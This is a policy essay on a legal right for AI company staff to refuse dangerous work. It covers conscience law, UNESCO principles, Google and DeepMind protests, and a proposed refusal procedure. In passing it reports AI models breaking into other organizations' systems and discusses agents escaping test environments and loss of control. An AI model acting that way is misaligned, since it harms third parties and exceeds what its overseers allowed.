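The ruling gives workers much less than a right to refuse. It relied on the First Amendment, which restricts governments, and Thomas won unemployment benefits from the state rather than his job back. Burger also wrote that the amendment's protection of religious exercise covers only beliefs "rooted in religion," so an employee who quit over a secular moral objection would need to show good cause under her state's ordinary rules. Unemployment benefits would also be little help to many AI researchers, since California's maximum has long been $450 a week.

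### Philosophical belief in Britain

Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects religious and philosophical beliefs, including secular ones. Tribunals decide which beliefs qualify using a test from *Grainger plc v Nicholson* (2009). Tim Nicholson, a property company's head of sustainability, said the company had made him redundant because he believed that humanity was heading for a climate catastrophe and that everyone had a moral duty to help prevent it.

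The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that such a belief could qualify. *The AI Conscientious Objector*, a blog post by the British HR firm Cintra, summarizes the test. The person must genuinely hold the belief, and it must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life. It must also be cogent, serious, cohesive and important, worthy of respect in a democratic society, and compatible with human dignity and other people's rights. Pacifism, humanism and ethical veganism have passed, while ordinary vegetarianism and Holocaust denial have failed.

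In a 2026 post, Cintra said that no tribunal had yet ruled on whether opposition to AI qualifies. The post describes an employee who objected to a training session that asked staff to draft a letter with AI. Sarah Gray, Cintra's head of outsourced HR, thought that attending such a session didn't amount to endorsing AI. An engineer whose manager orders her to build AI has a better argument, because she would be contributing to it.

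The judgment lists five requirements, and the one that Cintra merges with another is probably the most important for AI staff. The belief must not be "an opinion or viewpoint based on the present state of information available." That wording comes from the case of Andrew McClintock, a magistrate who asked not to hear cases in which he might have to place children with same-sex couples. He said there was too little evidence about how such children fared. The tribunal considered this an opinion about evidence, which new research could change, and ruled against him.

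An employee who says "we don't yet know enough to release this model safely" sounds a lot like McClintock. She would do better to present her view as Nicholson did, as a moral duty arising from a serious danger. The *Grainger* judge rejected the idea that a belief loses protection because it rests on science. This would help her, because her case would involve a good deal of technical evidence.

Even a protected belief doesn't automatically excuse an employee from a task, because British law has no equivalent of Title VII's duty to accommodate. The company can't dismiss her for holding the belief. If it dismisses her for disobeying an order that applies to everyone, she has to argue that the order puts people with her belief at a disadvantage. The company can then defend the order as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Training its main product is plainly a legitimate aim, so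 the dispute would be over whether the order was proportionate, including whether a colleague could easily have done the task.

### UNESCO's right to withdraw

Only one of these texts was written with researchers in mind. In November 2017 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018), which sets out principles on how to treat scientists. Under paragraph 16, researchers may speak openly about the ethical, human or ecological value of projects. They also have a right to withdraw from a project on grounds of conscience if the science is "dual use" or harms people's welfare, dignity or rights.

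"Dual use" usually describes technology with both civilian and military applications, or both good and harmful ones. Almost any advanced AI model fits either description, so an AI researcher would rarely have to show that her project undermines human welfare. The recommendation covers researchers regardless of employer, as well as technicians and support staff. It calls on employers to protect researchers from "retribution" and to define any necessary exceptions to these rights as explicitly and narrowly as possible.

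Nobody can enforce the UNESCO recommendation in court. The member states only recommended that governments adopt the laws or other measures its principles require and report to UNESCO on what they have done. Governments are only to "urge" private employers to follow paragraph 16. IYBSSD2022, the website of an international year of basic sciences, describes the text as "without having the status of law." The United States, which announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026, has even less reason to act on the recommendation.

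A union could still use the recommendation as a model and copy its sentence on withdrawal into a collective agreement. DeepMind's managers would find it hard to call the wording extreme, because Britain belongs to the organization that adopted it. A New Jersey employee could also cite the recommendation as evidence of public policy, although a judge would probably want something more specific about AI.

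### The three cases under conscience rules

The trainer, who loses under most danger laws, has the best claim here. She doesn't need to say when or how the harm would occur. But she objects to this run because its safeguards are inadequate, which suggests that she would launch one with better safeguards. This doesn't defeat her claim, since Thomas also objected to some steel products and not others, but the company will argue that she disagrees with its security budget rather than with the work. She should explain the principle behind her objection, for example that it is wrong to create something so dangerous before anyone can keep it from thieves. If a court accepts that as a moral belief, *Groff* gives her a good chance of an accommodation, since a colleague can start the run.

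The evaluator has the weakest claim of conscience, although his case was the strongest under several of the danger laws. He refuses because he thinks the network is open, and he would run the test as soon as someone closed it. He presumably also thinks it wrong to expose strangers to a hacking agent, but so does his manager, who disagrees only about the network. In Britain the evaluator would have the same problem as McClintock. A law on dangerous work suits his refusal much better, because the dispute is about a fact that a colleague could check in an afternoon.

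The deployer's belief also depends on test results, but her company is asking her to certify personally that she considers the model fit for release, and she doesn't. She is therefore also objecting to lying, and many people hold that objection as firmly as any religious rule. The company could let another senior manager sign at almost no cost. But approving releases is her job, and if she objected to one model after another, the company could argue that it was paying for a safety lead it couldn't use. Offering her an equivalent post elsewhere might satisfy Title VII, but it would also remove her from the release decision.

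The Church Amendments would help the three only if HHS paid for the work. If the deployer's model was developed under an HHS contract for vaccine research, for instance, and her approval was part of that work, paragraph (d) would let her refuse to give it, regardless of what her colleagues thought of the test results. If the company fired her anyway, she would depend on the Office for Civil Rights to act on her complaint.

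### Withholding what other people need

Critics of conscience laws in medicine argue that the laws let professionals impose their beliefs on patients. A woman who needs an abortion may live hours from another hospital, and only licensed staff can treat her. Betz notes that when HHS proposed in 2023 to rescind most of the 2019 rule, it highlighted public comments about access to care and discrimination against women and LGBTQ people. Some critics also suspect that conscience is a pretext for discrimination. Defenders reply that forcing objectors to take part drives them out of the profession and leaves patients with fewer nurses.

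Judges outside medicine have sided with the person who needs the service. Lillian Ladele, a marriage registrar in London, refused on religious grounds to conduct civil partnerships for same-sex couples. Colleagues could have covered for her, but the Court of Appeal ruled against her in 2009 because the local council was entitled to require all its registrars to serve everyone equally.

This objection has little force against people who build AI models. Nobody urgently needs an unreleased model, and a researcher who won't train it isn't turning away a particular person because of who that person is. A company might reply that its next model will help to discover medicines, so people will die if it is delayed. But if a colleague launches the training run instead, there is hardly any delay. The company's point would carry weight only if so many people refused that the work stopped, and then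 the company would have to consider why they had refused.

The objection is stronger against refusals by staff who protect the public. If a security engineer refuses to guard a model's weights because she thinks the model should never have existed, she leaves the public more exposed to the danger she objects to. An evaluator who refuses on principle to test hacking agents could have the same effect if nobody else has his skills, because the company may release the agent without knowing what it can do. People who maintain a model that hospitals already rely on are also much closer to the nurse's position than to the trainer's.

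Even an ordinary conscience right could make AI work less safe over time. If a company excused every objector from its largest training runs, only people without objections would work on them. Once the company has moved the trainer who noticed that a competent thief could copy the weights to another project, her replacement may not look for such problems.

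## What refusals and resignations have changed at AI companies

Staff have objected publicly to AI projects since at least 2018, most often at Google and most often over military work. Most signed letters, demonstrated or resigned, and few refused a task. It is usually hard to tell how much they influenced the company's later decisions.

### Project Maven

In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, a Defense Department program that used AI to analyze drone footage. About 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it in April, and Gizmodo reported in May that about a dozen had resigned over it. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published a set of AI principles. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Defense Department cloud contract, according to Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020).

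Few of the 3,000 signatories can have worked on Maven, so most were protesting rather than refusing a task. Google let the contract run out rather than ending the work early. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) attributes Google's decision to the petition. The timing supports this, but the letter had also reached the newspapers. Belfield notes that Google depends on the goodwill of consumers, while a company like Palantir, which sells data software to governments, relies on a few large clients. Bad publicity may have mattered as much as the risk of losing staff.

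The protest's influence on the JEDI decision is less clear. Google said it couldn't be sure the contract would fit its new principles, which the protest had helped bring about, but it also said it lacked the government certifications needed for parts of the work.

The military continued Maven without Google. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* describes Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps military personnel identify potential targets. Google's promise not to build AI for weapons lasted until February 2025.

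### The engineers who declined a task

Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that a group of engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build a security feature called an air gap, which physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed the feature to compete for sensitive military contracts. Colleagues called the engineers the Group of Nine. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said a senior executive postponed the feature after hearing their objections, and another said the group got the feature's scope reduced.

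The nine Google engineers came closest to exercising a right to refuse, because they declined a particular task and apparently kept their jobs. The law probably wouldn't have protected them, since their refusal looks like a partial strike, but Google seems to have given way because it needed them.

The engineers gained time, but Google didn't give up the market, and by 2026 it was supplying models to the Pentagon for classified use. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that departing researchers worried about what would happen once the models were on air-gapped military networks. Nobody outside Google can say how much of the delay the engineers caused, because the company's policy on military work also changed twice in those years.

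In April 2018, 50 researchers pledged to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed that one of its centers was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said that it would not work on such weapons. The researchers were refusing work, but KAIST didn't employ them and couldn't punish them. It is unclear whether KAIST changed its plans or only explained them.

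In November, 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day over sexual harassment. According to Belfield, the strike helped end the company's practice of forcing full-time staff to take disputes to private arbitration. The strikers wanted a change in their own working conditions, which a company can grant without giving up a customer.

### The 2026 letter against the Pentagon agreement

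Later letters achieved less. In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind, or 5 percent of its staff, asked its leaders to stop military customers using its technology and to set up a body to prevent it from happening again. Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts* quotes an employee who said months later that they had "received no meaningful response." Google had fired dozens of people that spring over the Project Nimbus protests, and the firings may have discouraged others from signing.

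In April 2026 about 600 Google employees signed a letter urging the company to refuse all classified military work. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google signed an agreement for such work anyway and called it an amendment to an existing contract.

The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose." It restricts domestic mass surveillance, as well as autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight and control. It is unclear whether the letter influenced these limits. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, thought they were no real restriction. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he describes sending his own proposed contract terms to Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind. Hassabis passed them to senior policy staff, and Turner heard nothing more before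 Google signed. Turner believes he may have made the Pentagon more hesitant, but he considers Google's terms weaker than OpenAI's.

Turner tried to change the deal from inside the company, and the 600 people who signed the 2026 letter protested. No published account describes anyone declining to prepare the models for the Pentagon. The letter's failure therefore doesn't show what a refusal by the engineers doing the work would have achieved.

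Google had also become harder to persuade. In 2018 it had no rule on weapons and was under pressure to write one, but by 2026 it had written one and deliberately dropped it. OpenAI and other companies were signing similar deals. The 2026 letter had about a fifth as many signatures as the letter against Maven.

### Liguori, Coxon and the other resignations

Turner resigned in June. René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android security, left the same month and also cited the Pentagon agreement. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, quit in early October. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London, worked her last day on October 20, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026).

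Liguori's project used machine learning to route electricity through power grids more efficiently, so she had no military task to refuse. HR NEWS reports that she helped organize a demonstration outside DeepMind's office in February. The day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, she stopped work in protest, using sick leave and vacation days she was entitled to, in what she called a personal sick-out. A right to refuse particular tasks would have done little for her, and probably little for Turner and Mayrhofer, who objected to what the company sold rather than to their own assignments.

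The resignations did not end the military contracts, but Liguori's departure drew attention to a clause in DeepMind's British contracts that forbids staff to criticize the company for the rest of their lives. Steinhorn credits Liguori with sharing the contract. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that she told the BBC about the ban and that, the same day, Kirsch posted the text of the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that the clause made no exception for protected whistleblowing.

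Current employees then checked their own contracts, and dozens joined a discussion of the clause on an internal messaging platform. On October 30 a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave. On November 3 a spokesperson said that Google had "recently" removed the post-employment restriction on criticism from its terms for new hires. Existing contracts did not change, although Steinhorn reported in December that the company was considering amending them too.

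This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company changing something after staff spoke out. Kirsch says he raised the clause in a formal disclosure in September and nothing happened. The executive's promise came nine days after the clause became public and responded to the internal discussion, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. But the word "recently" leaves open whether Google had changed the terms for new hires before Liguori resigned. British law already voids such a clause to the extent that it blocks protected whistleblowing, so the concession may matter most to people who were frightened by the wording.

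Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is harder to assess. NDTV reported that month that he had left before his shares vested and had warned that AI could kill all humans. He quit rather than refuse a particular assignment. Employees at several companies then began to discuss organizing, The Irish Times reported.

On September 12, within days of Coxon's departure, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together, and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Amodei had reasons to do this besides Coxon's departure. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. In July, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had called for a collective slowdown, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs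 de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. Anthropic also continued to release models, launching Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22.

### What researchers said they would do

The best-known survey on the subject dates from September and October 2019, when Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They asked each researcher about two military uses of AI, chosen at random from lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance for intelligence agencies, and logistics. Of those asked about the weapons, 58 percent strongly opposed colleagues working on them, compared with 6 percent for logistics.

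Thirty-one percent of respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organization decided to work on the weapons, and 25 percent said they would speak out publicly. Among those who opposed the work, 42 percent said they would resign or threaten to, and 75 percent said they would avoid the work themselves. These figures imply that a little over half of all respondents would have avoided the work. Respondents were much more willing to refuse a task than to leave, although most of them had no legal right to refuse one.

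Only 17 percent of the researchers contacted took part, and those who did were more likely to work in universities than those who didn't. The question was hypothetical, concerned the use of AI that researchers disliked most, and grouped threats to resign with resignations. In a much larger survey in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers for forecasts and views on risk, but not what they would do if their employer took on work they opposed.

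Resignations in 2026 suggest that far fewer than 31 percent leave. Only a handful of DeepMind's staff, who numbered about 4,000 in 2024, resigned publicly over the Pentagon agreement. Others may have left quietly, and Google's agreement differs from the survey's scenario because it at least nominally restricts autonomous weapons.

### Whether someone else will do it

A manager can tell the trainer that refusing is pointless because a colleague will launch the run tomorrow, and might add that the colleague will be less careful. If both claims are true, refusing hurts her a good deal and leaves the public slightly worse off.

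Chiodo (2026), in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, answers the first claim for mathematicians, who, like AI researchers, have skills that are hard to find. Few people can do the work, so it takes few refusals to stop it. Handing the work to a new team is also difficult, particularly if nobody on the old team will explain it. He adds that the manager's claim is logically the same as telling the objector that she will do the task if everybody else refuses, which is absurd. This reply shows only that the manager has assumed the task will get done, and the manager may have good reason to assume so.

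Whether a refusal stops a task depends mostly on how many colleagues could take it over. Suppose, taking the survey at face value, that each qualified colleague has a 55 percent chance of refusing too, independently of the others. Two colleagues would both refuse about 30 percent of the time, while ten would all refuse only about once in 400 times. Real refusals aren't independent, since one person's objection may persuade others, and most AI work is less unpopular than autonomous weapons. Still, a single refusal can plausibly stop a task that only three people understand, but hardly ever one that a whole department can do.

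That may be why the nine engineers got further by refusing to work on Maven than the 3,000 letter-writers would have. Most of the letter-writers had no work on the project to refuse. Replacing people who refuse is even easier across the industry, because a customer can go to another company, as the Pentagon did.

AI researchers are scarce. DeepMind has imposed long notice periods and agreements not to join competitors, and Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing* describes an accusation that some staff were on paid leave for up to a year. Google said its contracts followed market standards, but a company would hardly pay people not to work if it could replace them easily. In a 2019 interview that Belfield quotes, Hassabis said there weren't enough researchers to go around and that "researchers individually have a lot of power." Turner's experience in 2026 suggests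 they have much less when the company really wants a deal.

Even when the company finds a replacement, the search takes time. Chiodo argues that delay can be as good as prevention if the work is only useful for a while or if managers may soon change their minds. Delay helps the evaluator most, because someone needs only an afternoon to check the network. A few weeks could also help the trainer if the company used them to secure the weights. Delay would do little for the deployer unless the company used the time to run another test or improve its filters, because the model would otherwise be just as dangerous a month later.

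The second claim, that the replacement will be less careful, is stronger, and it applies best to people whose job is safety. A deployer who approves each release may block a bad one next year, but only if she still has that job. Turner rejects this reasoning in his own case. In Transformer, an AI newsletter, he answers colleagues who stay to steer the company by asking "What steering?" If they couldn't win a single binding term in the Pentagon agreement, he asks, when would they? He also argues that people who pledge not to support autonomous weapons, then stay silently at a company that sells AI for those weapons, teach others to ignore such pledges.

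Turner makes a strong case against staying silent, but a weaker one against staying at the company. An employee who stays can refuse one task and still review the next, and Turner could send Hassabis a proposal only because he worked there. The concern that a careless person would take over the work therefore favors refusing a particular task over quitting, provided that the company lets the objector keep her job.

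Managers also learn more from a refusal than from a petition. Signing a letter with 600 others carries little risk, so a manager learns only that many people are unhappy. If the engineer who best understands a training run risks her salary and shares by refusing to start it, the manager has reason to look again at the safeguards. Managers may still see the refusal as disloyalty, especially if she refuses often. A refusal is most convincing from someone who has launched earlier runs without complaint, although that history would also lead a court to question a claim of conscience.

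### Whether staff keep their leverage as AI does the research

Belfield wrote in 2020 that AI staff would lose bargaining power if the supply of trained people outgrew demand, or if companies moved from research to more routine work. Since then, AI models have started to do part of the research.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The share of code is also a poor guide to researchers' leverage, because a person may have decided what the code should do.

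OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern," a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) says that "people still set our research priorities." Help Net Security reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

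An independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), had a less impressive result. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. On this evidence, AI can already replace much of an engineer's work but not yet much of a senior researcher's judgment.

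AI agents could weaken the trainer's refusal most. Launching a run, watching it and restarting it after a hardware failure are well-defined tasks, so a company may soon be able to give them to an agent if she refuses. The deployer will be harder to replace, because her signature is meant to show that a person takes responsibility for the release. A company could also let an agent run the evaluator's test, but then there might be nobody to ask whether the network was sealed.

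Automation could also give the remaining researchers more leverage. If one researcher supervises work that ten used to do, her refusal holds up ten people's work. But a company then needs fewer researchers and can choose them more carefully, including for their willingness to go along with its plans, and those it passes over lose the chance to refuse.

DeepMind's union organizers told Steinhorn that staff should organize now, before companies can claim that automation makes researchers replaceable too. The organizers have an interest in urgency and have not yet won their ballot. Still, a company bound by a contract or law can't simply withdraw the right to refuse work when it needs its researchers less. The leverage that protected the nine engineers in 2018 would disappear if there were no longer a shortage of people who could do their work.

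## How a right to refuse AI work could be written

No AI-specific law has given staff a right to refuse work. The safety laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed, and the main bills in Congress, either protect people who report danger or don't cover employees. A drafter would have to add a right to refuse, but could take most of its parts from other laws.

### What AI law protects now

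The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792), which U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, would forbid employers to punish people for reporting a legal violation, a security weakness or a substantial danger to a manager, a regulator or Congress. It would also protect people who assist an official investigation. The bill would protect the evaluator if he told his manager that the network was open, but not if he then declined to run the test.

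*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, proposed an amendment that would protect a person who refuses a directive that she "reasonably believes" would require her to break a federal law or a state law on AI. Federal employees already have a similar protection. The amendment would give more protection for honest mistakes than California's section 1102.5(c), which doesn't mention belief, but it wouldn't help the trainer, the evaluator or the deployer as long as their companies break no law.

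It could still cover more than it seems to, because states have begun to turn companies' own safety promises into legal duties. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it breaks the safety framework the law makes it publish, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes a similar duty from January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) imposes one from 2028. If a company's framework promised a level of model-weight security that the company hadn't reached, the trainer could reasonably believe that launching the run would break state law.

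But the company writes the framework. In New York and Illinois, the company can also change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The employer therefore partly controls any right that depends on the framework.

The three state laws do little to protect refusals directly. SB 53's employee section, in the text on FindLaw, forbids retaliation for "disclosing" information and requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported a danger. It has no clause on declining work. None of the ten sections of New York's act deals with employees, though it preserves other legal rights, including those under Labor Law 740. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarizes the Illinois provisions as whistleblower protections and internal reporting for certain employees, plus a ban on retaliation for good-faith disclosures.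 Illinois also has a separate, older protection for employees who refuse to break the law, which may become useful to AI staff when the framework duty starts.

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create federal safety duties for developers but has no employee protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking the bill and might advance it without him.

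Obernolte also sponsored the House version of the whistleblower bill. congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists no progress after its introduction in May 2025. In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues were still urging readers to contact their senators about the Senate version. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and anyone who reintroduces the bills could add a refusal clause.

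### Who could refuse, and which tasks

A refusal clause should cover anyone the company tells to do the task, including managers, whom the National Labor Relations Act leaves out. The easiest choice would be to copy SB 53's definition of a covered employee, which includes staff responsible for assessing or managing risk. But that definition would cover the evaluator and the deployer and probably not the trainer, although she may know more about the security of the weights than anyone on the risk team.

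The Senate bill already covers contractors, so they are also simple to include. Outside evaluators are harder because their own organization employs them, and it often tests a model under an unpaid partnership with the developer, so the developer is neither their employer nor their client. Gitau and colleagues would therefore extend whistleblower protection to any person with access to a nonpublic AI system under a written agreement. The same wording would suit a refusal clause, and should stop the developer from demanding that the evaluator's organization take him off the project.

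Protecting the organization itself would go too far. If a testing firm declines a job, the developer has to be free to hire another firm, or there might be no test at all.

The clause could list the tasks it covers as training, testing, releasing or giving access to a model. This would be clearer than covering any ordered duty, as the seamen's law does, because an AI company has thousands of duties that endanger nobody. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act apply mainly to frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Using that definition would keep small companies out of the clause, but it would also exclude a small model trained only on virus genomes, which might be more dangerous than a much larger chatbot.

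The clause also has to settle whether someone who does the job in a safer way has refused it, a question that divided the judges in Alphonse Maddin's trucking case. It can protect an employee who insists on a named safeguard. An evaluator who offered to run the test once the machines were disconnected from the internet would then have the same protection as one who refused outright.

### Whose danger, how likely and how soon

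The right should cover danger to anyone, since a clause limited to the worker's own safety would repeat OSHA's problem. It is harder to decide how serious the harm must be. SB 53 and similar legislation use "catastrophic risk," which means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. That threshold may suit a law on what companies must publish, but it is too high to protect an evaluator who refuses to run an agent that might break into one hospital.

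The FRONTIER Act's term "critical safety incident" is more useful because it covers unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The New York and Illinois laws count those two events only if they cause death or bodily injury. The federal wording would cover the trainer's fear of theft, and probably the evaluator's fear that an agent will leave its test environment.

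"Substantial and specific danger" is the best available phrase for how likely the harm must be. New York's section 740 uses it, and Gitau and colleagues point to three decades of federal case law on it. They object to the Senate bill's added requirement that the company has failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger, because an employer could point to almost any response, even a cosmetic one, and argue that the employee had no protection. A refusal clause should let whoever reviews the refusal judge the company's response, and shouldn't require the employee to prove in advance that it was inadequate.

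The FRONTIER Act also defines acceptable risk as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A regulator might be able to weigh these, but an engineer with a launch that afternoon can't, and the refusal clause shouldn't require her to. It should require only that a reasonable person could share her belief, which is a looser standard than OSHA's requirement that a reasonable person "would conclude" the same.

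Timing is the hardest of these choices. A better test than whether the harm is imminent is whether anyone could reliably prevent it after the task has begun. Requiring imminent harm would exclude the trainer and the deployer, but ignoring timing would let an employee refuse today's work because of something that might happen in ten years. The definition of danger in the Canada Labour Code works partly like the better test, since it covers a serious threat that could arise before anyone can correct the hazard. A refusal to publish a model's weights would qualify, even if a criminal would need months to use them. The claim would be weaker if the company offered the model only through its own chat service and could still withdraw it.

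### The Canadian procedure

A clause also needs a way to handle disagreement over whether a refusal was justified. Under OSHA's rule, a worker who refuses may wait years for a court to decide whether she was right. The Canada Labour Code has a procedure with several stages that takes place while the worker is still in her job. Its safety rules cover federally regulated industries such as banks, airlines, railways and telecommunications.

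Under section 128, an employee may refuse to use a machine, work in a place or carry out an activity if she has reasonable cause to believe that it endangers her or, in most cases, a fellow employee. Danger to the public doesn't count, so the section wouldn't protect the trainer, the evaluator or the deployer. But an AI law could copy the procedure that follows a refusal.

The employee must report her refusal to the employer without delay. The employer must investigate immediately, in her presence, and write a report. If it agrees there is a danger, it must act at once to protect employees and must tell the workplace safety committee what it has done.

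If they disagree, she may continue to refuse, and the committee chooses two of its members to investigate, one from the employees' side and one from management's. These two also investigate in her presence, and they give the employer a written report with any recommendations. The employer then decides whether there is a danger.

If the employer finds no danger and the employee still disagrees, she may keep refusing while the employer notifies the federal labor authorities. If an official declines to investigate because the matter is trivial or she is acting in bad faith, she must return to the task. Otherwise the official investigates. If the official finds a danger, the employer receives an order to deal with it, and she may refuse until it complies. If the official finds no danger, her right to refuse ends, but she has ten days to appeal to the Canada Industrial Relations Board.

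Under this procedure, the employee knows at every stage whether she may still refuse, and she stays protected until an official rules against her. The employer gets a chance to fix the problem before anyone outside hears about it. In the evaluator's case, the first stage might be enough, because he and his manager could inspect the network together that afternoon.

Two exceptions in section 128 also matter for AI. An employee may not refuse work if the danger is a normal condition of her employment. An AI company could claim this exception for almost everything an evaluator does, so a drafter should leave it out. An employee also may not refuse if doing so would put another person's life, health or safety directly in danger. An AI clause should include this exception, because some refusals would make the public less safe.

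### Obstruction by a few

Employers would object that a few determined staff could use the procedure to delay every model. The Canadian code partly addresses this objection. After the investigations and appeals are over, an employer may discipline an employee if it can show that she willfully abused the right. It may also reclaim wages from an employee who knew she had no grounds to refuse.

These penalties deter refusals made in bad faith, but they don't prevent repeated sincere ones. Ten researchers who honestly feared the same training run could refuse one after another and start ten investigations. The FRONTIER Act addresses a similar problem. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order suspending work on a dangerous model, but a second order against the same work would have to rest on materially different facts. A refusal clause could likewise let each danger delay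 a task only once, however many people raised it.

Employers would still bear some burden, because ten researchers who found ten different problems could cause ten delays. The company would then have to deal with the problems in its model as well as the refusals by its staff.

### Who decides

Senator Edward Markey's *Right to Override Act*, a U.S. Senate bill on AI in health care, would let the worker decide alone, the opposite of Canada's approach. A nurse or doctor could override a diagnosis or treatment recommended by hospital software if, in her own judgment, that was appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. Her employer couldn't punish her for it, including through bad performance reviews, retaliatory investigations or the removal of a duty. Employers also couldn't share data showing which professionals override the software.

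This works in medicine because the professional has a license, acts within a defined scope of practice and answers for one patient at a time. AI staff have no license, and a refusal to launch a training run affects an entire company, so it is reasonable for somebody to review it. But signing a release does resemble a clinical decision, because the deployer is giving her own professional judgment, and no review can make that judgment for her. A clause could forbid employers to make anyone sign a safety statement that she doesn't believe, so the company would have to find somebody who did believe it.

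Markey's bill also requires a committee on clinical AI with at least as many non-managers as managers, including representatives of any union. The committee meets quarterly to advise on policy, so it is too slow to rule on a refusal. Canada's pair of investigators is quicker, and an AI company could choose them from a standing committee with the same makeup as Markey's. Both investigators should already have access to the model, so that investigating a refusal reveals no secrets to anyone new.

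One could object to the outside stage on the grounds that the decider would learn trade secrets and wouldn't understand the technology. The Labor Department is a poor choice on both counts. It has long experience with retaliation cases, but it would struggle to judge whether a test result shows that a model can help someone make a pathogen.

The FRONTIER Act would create a better candidate. It would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their safety practices continuously. These organizations would already see unredacted documents and systems under confidentiality rules, and the public couldn't obtain their reports through freedom-of-information requests. An organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have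 to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

A refusal law could let such an organization decide the technical question of whether the danger exists, and let the Labor Department decide whether the company punished someone for refusing. The department would need the organization's conclusion but not the model's secrets. The weakness is that the developer chooses and hires the organization. The bill requires conflict-of-interest rules, and the government could revoke a license, but an organization that wants to keep a client still has a reason to side with management. An employee should at least be able to ask the government to appoint a different organization for her case.

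The same bill could conflict with a stronger refusal law that let a labor official halt a training run. It would make the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict work on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that section. It would be simpler for the outside organization's decision to apply only to the workers. If the organization found a danger, the person who refused and any colleague asked to take over could decline the task until the company removed the danger.

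A state version would have a different problem, because the bill would block states from imposing new obligations on developers for safety disclosures, incident reports and outside assessments. A simple ban on punishing people who refuse work probably falls outside those subjects, but a state-run review of each refusal might count as an outside assessment. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's new version would displace only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

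### Work and pay in the meantime

In Canada, when an employee refuses dangerous work, the employer may offer them reasonable alternative work. Employees left without work by a refusal are normally paid until work resumes or their shift ends, whichever comes first. Many AI staff are on salaries, and an outside review could take two weeks, so a clause should guarantee full pay until the review is decided. Share awards should also continue to vest, because they are often worth more to AI staff than wages. These costs are small for the company.

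The more important question is whether somebody else may do the refused task. Canadian law lets the employer give it to another employee while the official investigates, provided the replacement is qualified, knows about the refusal and the reasons for it, and isn't in danger as far as the employer can reasonably tell. The last condition would be meaningless for AI work, because a colleague who launches a run from her desk is safe. A drafter could instead require a written explanation of why the public isn't in danger, with a named manager taking responsibility for it, much as offshore stop-work rules do.

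The second condition is the most valuable because a replacement who has read the refusal may refuse too. If few people can do the work, the company may then have to take the danger seriously.

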